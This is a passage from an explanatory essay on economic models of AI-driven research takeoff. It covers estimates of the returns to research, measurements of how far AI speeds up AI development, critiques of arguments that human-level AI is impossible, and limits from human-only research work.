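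But a λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. We would expect a λ below 1, since researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The estimate may be too high because these researchers also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and it attributes to them progress that the computers made possible. The returns to research determine whether progress explodes, but its speed depends on λ and β separately. If λ were 0.5 and the returns to research were the same, r would be only 1.14, and the tenfold speed-up would take 44 months instead of 17. Software would also have to become about 15 million times better along the way, compared with about 370 times in the original calculation.

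Chan and colleagues warn that growing computing power may have inflated the estimates. Some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If computing power stopped growing, as in the case studied with models of a software explosion, the returns might be lower than the historical record suggests. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research effort and could bias the estimates in either direction.

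Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid part of this problem by counting computing power as research effort alongside people. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that training a system to a given level takes about a third as much computing power as it did the year before. If research effort also triples each year, the returns are 1, which is the threshold. However, published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small systems to tenfold a year when they cover every stage of development. With the same growth in effort, the returns would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

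The most recent calibration, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), has the same uncertainty. Its central estimate of the returns to efficiency research is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. That share ranges from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

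The table converts these results into the returns exponent, assuming that machines do all the research and that λ = 1. It includes Bloom and colleagues' figures for comparison.

| Field | Returns to research (λ/β) | Range | Returns exponent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.3 | not estimated here | −1.1 |
| Computer chips (Bloom and colleagues) | 5 | not estimated here | 1.8 |
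| Computer chess (Eth and Davidson) | 0.8 | wide | 0.75 |
| Linear programming (Eth and Davidson) | 1.1 | wide | 1.1 |
| Image recognition (Eth and Davidson) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.3 (0.75 to 1.6) |
| Learning from less data in games (Eth and Davidson) | 1.6 | wide | 1.4 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Eth and Davidson) | 3.5 | wide | 1.7 |
| Three AI subfields (Chan and colleagues) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 | 1.2 to 1.5 (−0.6 to 1.7) |
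| AI, counting computers as effort (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 0.4 to 2.1 | 1.0 (−0.7 to 1.5) |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.1 (−0.2 to 1.6) |

Most of the software estimates are above 1, but nearly all of their ranges include values below 1, and the estimates are not independent because they share data and methods. They are better evidence that an explosion is possible than that it would happen at any particular speed. They also count against Roth's impression that the required returns would be very unusual, because several kinds of software research seem to have met his condition while people were doing all the work.

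### Testing the loop on whole economies

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) modelled the historical loop in which population and technology feed each other. As Ord recounts, Kremer found that over the last million years the percentage growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size. If P is population, this means dP/dt = kP², which is the power law with r = 2.

Kremer also tested the idea on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have ended up with better technology. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the population had died out. The ranking fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops,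 animals and climates.

The main result has weaknesses too. Population figures for the distant past are educated guesses, and the relationship broke down in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow even though the population was still rising. The result is also hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' findings. In its simplest form, Kremer's model has no fishing-out effect (β = 0), while US data since the 1930s imply a β of about 3. Either ideas became much harder to find in modern times or the two studies measure different things. Either way, we can't simply apply r = 2 to AI. Kremer's work does show that economists could test a model with a singularity against history, and that the model did fairly well for a very long period before it failed.

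The economist William Nordhaus asked whether computing was about to cause a similar acceleration. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), he built a growth model that allowed for a singularity and derived signs that should appear as one approached. In his model, if computing can easily replace other things, people will spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper, until the whole economy grows at the pace of computing. If it can't, slow-growing activities such as nursing and building will take up more of the economy and hold back its growth.

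Most of the tests failed. The goods whose prices had fallen fastest had not, in general, taken a growing share of spending. Productivity growth was not speeding up, and the capital stock was not growing ever faster relative to output. Two trends were consistent with an approaching singularity. Capital was receiving a rising share of national income, and computers and software made up a growing share of capital. But both were changing so slowly that, when Nordhaus extrapolated them, the singularity was about a century or more away.

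Nordhaus therefore used a takeoff model to argue that takeoff was distant, and the model was useful because it helped him work out what to look for. His tests are weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do research, since his data come from a period when they couldn't. The tests might also miss the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. This would hardly show up in national statistics at first. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. During that period, AI companies had automated much of their own programming.

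In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that machines can already do research. Their model includes several research sectors, each of which can make the others more productive, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. This is compatible with Nordhaus's estimate of a century, because he extrapolated from an economy in which people do the research, while Davidson and colleagues calculated what would follow if machines did.

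### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI now does some AI research, so people can also try to measure the loop directly. In the most careful early attempt, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on 246 real tasks in the first half of 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

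AI systems have improved greatly since then, but most of the later figures are self-reports, which proved unreliable in that trial. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about 4 times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. METR's forecasting model from February 2026 assumes a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times and a β between 0.3 and 1, but its developer describes such inputs as basically educated guesses.

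The companies have also published counts of work done. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They add that AI was doing 1% of the company's research and development by itself, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are large changes, but a company's output of code can grow faster than its research progress.

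The newest estimate, which Lifland and colleagues derived in November 2026 from METR's assessment of Anthropic, is of a 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress. This is the most relevant figure for a takeoff model because it covers everything that slows research down, not just the tasks that AI does well. However, it relies on METR's uncertain judgement about a single company.

None of these figures shows by itself whether the loop can sustain an acceleration. That depends on how much *extra* research each further gain in capability produces. If AI made research four times as fast and then stopped getting more useful, progress would be faster but would not keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the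 index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

They then compare Claude Opus 4.8 with a Claude model from February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. It would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

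That conclusion is uncertain, partly because the 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, the highest estimate, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also note that each point seems to be worth more than it used to be, so an average since early 2025 may hide a recent rise. However, companies now use far more computing power to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this makes total research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies lower returns.

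### Whether growth economics had already said this

A reader who knows some economics may feel that takeoff models have added little so far. Kremer published a population model with a singularity in 1993, and Jones published the central equation in 1995. Bloom and colleagues measured the fishing-out effect without mentioning an intelligence explosion. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy openly uses standard growth models to predict how research spending turns into better software and hardware, and standard models of automation to predict how much AI speeds this up. Someone who wants to understand research productivity and doesn't expect human-level AI could read the economists and skip the takeoff models.

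Much of this objection is correct. The threshold λ = β follows from Jones's equation in one line of algebra. The most useful lesson in this section, to compare how fast a technology improves with how fast its research effort grows, applies even if machines never do research. Economists have also corrected some claims about takeoff. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the economics that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself. They find that machines that can produce more machines are a more reliable route to much faster growth.

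Work on takeoff has also contributed ideas of its own. Jones's equation becomes a takeoff model if technology can supply its own researchers. As Ord points out, Solomonoff made that move in 1985, ten years before Jones's paper, and the roboticist Hans Moravec made it in 1999. In Kremer's similar loop, a new researcher takes twenty years to grow up, whereas in Solomonoff's, anyone with the money can buy one. Writers on takeoff therefore had to think about how long one turn of the loop takes, which had mattered much less when the loop ran through human generations.

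They also had to ask what kind of labour an AI supplies. In Jones's equation, research effort is a single quantity, so enough beginners can replace any expert. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, which determines the share of research tasks it can do. He shows that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress, and if only capability improves, companies have to spread a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks.

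As Tadepalli acknowledges, the mathematics again comes from economists, who had already used such task models to study automation. He adds the double condition and a way to test it. Using METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take people, he estimates the returns on the capability side at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of his simulations, which is surprising because most public discussion is about what AI can do, not how efficiently it can do it.

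Other additions concern who shares in the gains. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, if organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. A regulator who checked each company separately could miss this. The same applies to ordinary science, where laboratories also build on one another's results.

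The objection that takeoff models are redundant also conflicts with the claim that they are empty. If the models only repeat what growth economists have found about real research, they describe something in the actual world, and would still do so if human-level AI never arrived.

The clearest sign that these models aren't wholly redundant is the data their makers are now asking for. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI researchers, which growth economists had no reason to ask about before such researchers existed.

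## Working out what is left if human-level AI is impossible

Takeoff models could still be useful even if someone proved that machines can never match people at everything, because the equations only require machines that do AI research. Their usefulness would depend on the human-only share, q, which is the fraction of that research that only people could do. When q = 1, people do all the research and the model reduces to Jones's original equation. Most takeoff models built on that equation assume that q = 0.

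Arguments that machines can't understand or be conscious don't change q or anything else in a takeoff model, unless someone also shows that research requires understanding or consciousness. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but he granted that the answers could be as good as a native speaker's. Similarly, if a machine that understands nothing finds a better way to train AI, the next machine will still be better.

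### Gödel's theorem

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue against machine minds in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two later books.

1. A machine that does mathematics follows some system of rules, F.
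2. If F is consistent, there is a sentence, roughly "F cannot prove this sentence", that is true but that F cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't, and the same goes for every possible machine.

The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To know that the sentence itself is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could check this for a system complicated enough to match a human mind.

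Penrose later tried to close this gap. Suppose mathematicians know that their own methods are sound, meaning they never lead to a false theorem. If they learned that those methods were equivalent to F, they would know that F was sound, and could see the truth of a sentence that F can't prove. He concluded that their methods can't be equivalent to F. Chalmers answered that the contradiction comes from claiming to know one's own soundness, and that it arises whether or not the mind is a machine.

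Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would remove very little from a takeoff model. It concerns sentences constructed so that a particular formal system can't prove them, and AI researchers hardly ever need to prove such a sentence. Nearly all the theorems mathematicians publish follow from one standard set of axioms, so a machine limited to those axioms could in principle prove them too.

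People often take the argument to show something broader, that machines lack the insight to do real mathematics. That claim does conflict with what AI now does. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. AI systems have since proved new theorems.

### Complex systems

The most detailed recent case that human-level AI is impossible is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith.

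1. To build AGI, engineers need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to get it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith conclude that AGI is impossible, and so is any machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that its behaviour depends on a long history and not only on its last few states, so past data never provide a reliable sample of what it will do next. They claim that mathematics rules out AGI, much as physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, and not merely that engineers lack the skill today. The second edition,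 from 2025, keeps the same core argument.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that current mathematical techniques fail. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type" of mathematical model, which leaves room for unknown types. Rapaport also notes that the textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

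His other, more damaging objection is that we may not need a perfect model of the brain, even if nobody can build one. People cope with a complex world without predicting it exactly, and a machine only has to perform about as well as they do. A self-driving car, for example, should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety.

Experience since 2023 supports Rapaport. Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI, and their first edition has a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Programmers now direct AI agents in ordinary language, and the agents write working software without emulating anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the agents haven't mastered language, but if agents can write software without that mastery, they may be able to do research without it too.

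They also argue separately that an intelligence explosion is impossible. A machine that set out to build a more intelligent machine would need human help, at least at first, so it would have to persuade people to pursue very complicated goals. They argue that only an AGI could do that, and that AGI is impossible. This argument may apply to a machine acting on its own initiative, but a company that wants better AI doesn't need persuading. Anthropic already delegates a growing share of its research to AI, though it says in *When AI builds itself* that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. So even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about AGI, it doesn't follow that q is large.

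### Learning human behaviour from examples

Another argument is about how long problems take to solve as they get bigger. A problem is *intractable* if that time grows so fast that no computer could handle large cases. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable.

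They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. This is a very low standard for human-like AI, yet they conclude that no tractable method can meet it.

The proof links her task to a puzzle that computer scientists have already shown to be intractable. The solver receives a stream of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. According to the proof, if the engineer had a tractable method for learning human behaviour, she could solve the puzzle by applying the method to the stream and seeing whether it succeeded. Since the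 puzzle is intractable, no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a gap in this argument. The puzzle's examples can come from almost any source, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is one source with a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. A method could fail at the puzzle because it can't handle scrambled data, and still work on human behaviour.

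The same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, though machines can learn this easily. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is among the hard cases. They would also have to account for learning methods suited to a particular kind of data, as some neural networks are to images. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim to have shown that learning human cognition is tractable.

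Even a repaired proof would have a limited effect on takeoff models, because it would apply to machines that learn to behave like people by copying them. Coding agents also train on problems with checkable answers, where copying people isn't the aim. Van Rooij and colleagues call today's systems "at best decoys" and worry that they distort our picture of human thought. That may be a good reason for psychologists not to treat them as models of the mind, but a system that writes a better training program contributes to self-improvement even if it doesn't think like a person.

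### Problems that get hard too fast

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used a similar idea in 2012 to argue against the intelligence explosion itself. Chalmers had argued that an explosion would follow if people built AI by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott replied that no such method exists unless P = NP.

Many puzzles, such as finding a school timetable without clashes, have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. If P = NP, then whenever a program can check answers quickly, some program can also find them quickly. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP, in which case no program can solve the hardest of these puzzles in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size.

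Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that P probably doesn't equal NP, but thought McDermott had set the wrong standard. He required each improved program to solve every puzzle up to a size that grew with each improvement. An intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve the hardest puzzles either.

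In a takeoff model, McDermott's point affects the fishing-out effect β and not q. Suppose every improvement in AI required the exact solution of a larger puzzle, and adding one item to the puzzle doubled the work. Doubling the computing power would then let the machine solve a puzzle only one item larger. This is Roth's logarithmic rule, under which progress almost stops. But if AI research were like this, the computing power needed for image recognition would not have halved every nine months for a decade. Researchers mostly look for approximate solutions that work on typical cases, which can be far easier to find than exact ones.

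### The case for possibility

In 1936, Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right program and enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch later proposed that a universal computer could also simulate any finite physical system. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* of Landgrebe and Smith's book cites this principle against them. If quantum mechanics is enough to describe reality, quantum computers can emulate every physical process. An ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. A researcher's brain is a physical system, so some program would reproduce what it does.

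Penrose rejects this because he thinks the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate, but physicists haven't found any such process. Landgrebe and Smith instead doubt that anyone could write down the program. The universality argument doesn't rule this out, because a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. It also doesn't limit how much energy the simulation would need, which might be more than anyone will ever have. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that human-level AI is impossible in principle, but a weak reason to expect anyone to build it.

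Human-level AI also wouldn't guarantee unlimited self-improvement. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that people might be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves while neither they nor the machine could build a more intelligent one. He discusses sceptics who called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". They could point to programs such as EURISKO, whose gains soon ran out, and add that chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. They also argued that any system that learns quickly must start with strong assumptions, which limit what it can learn.

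Hall considered the scientific community the best evidence for the opposing view. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifetime, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. If a machine can do a scientist's work, many machines can do the work of a scientific community.

That reply depends on machines doing all of a scientist's work, which recent sceptics doubt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which would prevent AI trained mainly on the products of human thought from getting beyond existing human concepts. Such machines could work through everything that today's concepts allow, but would then have to wait for a person to think of a new one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a similar division of labour, in which AI takes over routine work and people still have to supply the novelty. If either idea is right, q never reaches zero,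 and we can calculate the consequences.

### If people and machines can't replace each other

Suppose a research project takes a fixed amount of human-only work and a fixed amount of work that machines can do. If machines do their part s times as fast as people did, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (q + (1 − q)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 worked out how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run one step at a time. With q = 0.1, machines that work 10 times as fast make the project 5.3 times as fast, and machines that work 100 times as fast make it 9.2 times as fast. No machine can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the human part still takes a tenth of the original time. In general, the limit is 1/q, or 100 times as fast when q = 0.01.

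If the limit is fixed and there is any fishing-out, growth can't be singular. Once machine labour is abundant, research proceeds at a constant multiple of its old pace, and r falls back to 1 − β, its value for human researchers alone.

But a limited speed-up can be very large. Suppose that a fixed team of people starts improving some software at a rate that, if sustained, would double its efficiency in a year, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. Because ideas get harder to find, the team would take 26 years to make the software 100 times as efficient. With q = 0.1 and unlimited machine help, it would take 2.6 years. By then, the percentage rate of improvement would have fallen back to its original level, and it would keep falling. This is also a fizzle, but it would matter to anyone planning for the next 26 years.

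The human-only share may also depend on which projects people choose. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. If machine labour is cheap, a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments on each human idea instead of ten, so the human part becomes a smaller fraction of the work.

### If machines can partly make up for people

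Amdahl's law assumes that extra machine work can't make up for missing human work, though it often can to some extent. For example, a laboratory that is short of good judgement about which experiments to run can partly compensate by running more of them.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ = 0, the two kinds of work are like car bodies and engines, and extra engines are useless without more bodies. The higher σ is, the more easily one kind can make up for the other. For any σ below 1, Tadepalli derives a limit on the research that a fixed human staff can do with unlimited machine help. As a multiple of what the staff could do alone, the limit is

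(1/q)^(1/(1 − σ)).

When σ = 0, this is just 1/q. The table shows how quickly it rises.

| Human-only share q | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | about 370 | about 760,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 | about 580 billion |

A laboratory would need a huge machine workforce to get near the larger figures, because total research can't exceed what all the workers, human and machine, could do if each could do any task. In Tadepalli's model, the human-only share q makes no difference until the ratio of machine to human labour exceeds (1 − q)/q, which is 9 for q = 0.1 and 99 for q = 0.01. Until then, people can move to the tasks that machines can't do. This assumes that anyone can move to any of those tasks, which is optimistic if only a few people are good at them.

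At σ = 1 the limit disappears. A standard formula for this case is

L = H^q (CA)^(1 − q),

where L is total research labour, H is the number of human researchers and CA is machine labour, as before. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (H^q (CA)^(1 − q))^λ A^(1 − β).

If H and C are fixed, collecting the powers of A gives

r = 1 − β + λ(1 − q).

With λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and q = 0.2, r is 1.14, so growth is singular even though a fifth of the work always requires humans. Each doubling of capability takes 9% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, capability reaches infinity after 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years if q = 0. The human-only share therefore delays the singularity, but with these values of λ and β it would have to be at least 37.5% to prevent it.

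In general, growth is singular only when q, the human-only share, is below 1 − β/λ, so the threshold depends on the returns to research, λ/β. If the returns are 1.4, Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition, the threshold is 29%. If they are 4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, it is 75%. If they are 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency research, a human-only share of 7% is enough to prevent a singularity.

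This version makes a strong assumption about how well machines can substitute for people. With q = 0.2, a laboratory that cut its human staff from 1,000 people to one could maintain its pace of research with 5.6 times as much machine labour. That is hard to believe if the staff supplied ideas that no machine can have.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* shows how much depends on this assumption. Using a formula of the same kind, it finds that explosive growth requires AI to automate only 13% of tasks, but it notes that the formula assumes there are no bottlenecks. If there are bottlenecks, extra AI workers add less and less, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

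### Estimates of substitutability

Whether a permanent human-only share prevents an explosion therefore depends largely on whether σ is below 1. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range of 0 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. All of these values would impose a limit, but they come partly from data on how workers and equipment replace each other across the whole economy. Nobody has measured σ directly for human and machine researchers, because machine researchers are new.

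The closest measurements concern research labour and the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies shifted strongly towards computing power, as expected if the two can easily replace each other. The study estimates σ at 2.58.

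But an experiment on a leading model needs more computing power every year, because the models keep getting bigger. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu don't know which to prefer.

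If σ is near zero here, a shortage of experiments could stop an explosion even if q = 0. An explosion with fixed computing power would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes a middle position, with σ = 1 in its research equation and weights of 0.7 on thinking and 0.3 on physical inputs, based on labour's share of US research spending. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 as before, r would be 1.06, only just high enough for a singularity.

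Economic history is some evidence for a low σ. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they have taken over in the US economy has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth hasn't exploded, because output also depends on "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

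Researchers looking for such bottlenecks in AI development haven't yet found one that clearly holds. In a July 2026 note, METR lists shortages of data, computing power and experiments as possible causes of a fizzle, but doesn't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later study of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

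That study also puts a rough upper limit on q, the human-only share. If σ = 0, research can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/q, so if AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, q is at most 59%. A higher σ or a smaller speed-up would weaken this limit. Lorica reports that METR's estimates of the overall acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, and the low end would allow a human-only share of more than 90%. Readers can't check the details because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also judged that AI mostly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, according to a summary by Globaia.

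### When takeoff models would be idle

So far q has been constant. Tadepalli lets it shrink as AI improves, without ever reaching zero. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Starting from 50%, the human-only share would fall to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. As it shrinks, the limit on research keeps rising, so an explosion can happen even with σ below 1.

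To rule out an explosion in this way, a sceptic therefore has to show that q can't fall below some fixed level and that machines can't make up for the missing human work. Showing that machines will never do everything isn't enough. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that a task is hard for AI only if it takes people a long time. But a short task, such as deciding which question is worth asking, could also be impossible to automate, and that would set a minimum for q. None of the impossibility arguments includes a figure for that minimum.

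Takeoff models would be of little use for forecasting if humans always had to do nearly all AI research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* quotes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI can profitably automate only 4.6% of tasks in the economy. If machines could never do more than 4.6% of AI research, even unlimited machine labour would speed it up by only 5% with σ = 0, or by 13% with σ = 0.61. The feedback loop would be too weak to matter, and a model of human research would give almost the same forecast, though a takeoff model might still teach us something. But such a low limit is hard to reconcile with AI writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code, even though writing code is only one part of AI research.

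## Deciding whether a model of something impossible can still teach

If the sceptic is right, and some theorem guarantees that people will always have to do part of AI research, then an equation for machines that do all of it (q = 0) describes something that can never happen. The equation could still be useful, because scientists often learn about real things from models of things that don't exist, including some that couldn't exist.

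### Three sexes, a perfect engine and an oracle

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the geneticist R. A. Fisher remarked that no practical biologist would work out in detail what would happen to organisms with three or more sexes. Yet he asked what else a biologist should do to understand why there are always two.

Fisher didn't do the exercise there, but a simple version shows what he meant. Suppose each offspring needs one parent of every sex, and an animal has a 10% chance per season of finding a partner of any given sex. With two sexes, it can breed in 10% of seasons. With three, it has to find two partners, and can breed in only 1%. Suppose instead that any two animals of different sexes can breed. If the sexes are equally common, half the population are possible partners when there are two sexes, two-thirds when there are three, and nine-tenths when there are ten.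 A third sex would therefore be a handicap if all three were needed to breed, but an advantage if any two were enough. Someone who looked only at animals with two sexes might not notice this difference, and a biologist still has to explain why animals don't have the advantageous kind of third sex.

Some fungi and single-celled organisms have many mating types, so three sexes aren't impossible. But Fisher also defended using stranger cases. He said that mathematicians treat the actual case as one of a much wider family, and that even "possibilities" was too narrow a word for its members. Mathematicians describe an alternating current using the square root of minus one. No meter shows an imaginary current, but the calculation gives the correct real current.

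In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot described a perfect heat engine. Like a steam engine, it takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. But it has no friction, and heat passes only between bodies at practically the same temperature. Nobody can build such an engine, and it would produce no power because the heat would take forever to pass. Since it wastes nothing, it could also run backwards, using work to move heat from cold to hot.

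The modern form of Carnot's argument shows why this matters for real engines. Suppose the perfect engine turns 60 of every 100 units of heat into work, and an inventor claims to get 70 between the same two temperatures. Use 60 of those 70 units to run the perfect engine backwards. It takes 40 units of heat from the cold side and returns 100 to the hot side. The hot side is now back where it started. The cold side received 30 units and lost 40, and 10 units of work are left over. The two engines together would be turning the heat of a single cold body into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. No engine can therefore beat the perfect one, whose efficiency is

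1 − (cold temperature)/(hot temperature),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 550°C and cooling water at 25°C, that is 64%. Real steam power stations manage around 40%. An engineer who knows the limit can see how much there is to gain from better machinery, and that going beyond 64% would take hotter steam or colder water.

Oracle machines solve problems that no algorithm can solve. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) compares an oracle machine to an ordinary computer with an extra port for a device that correctly answers every yes-or-no question about one particular problem. One problem that no algorithm can solve is the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If some program H could do this, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of whatever H predicts,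 so H would be wrong about D. Turing published a proof of this kind in 1936, and three years later he considered what a machine could do if it were given the answers.

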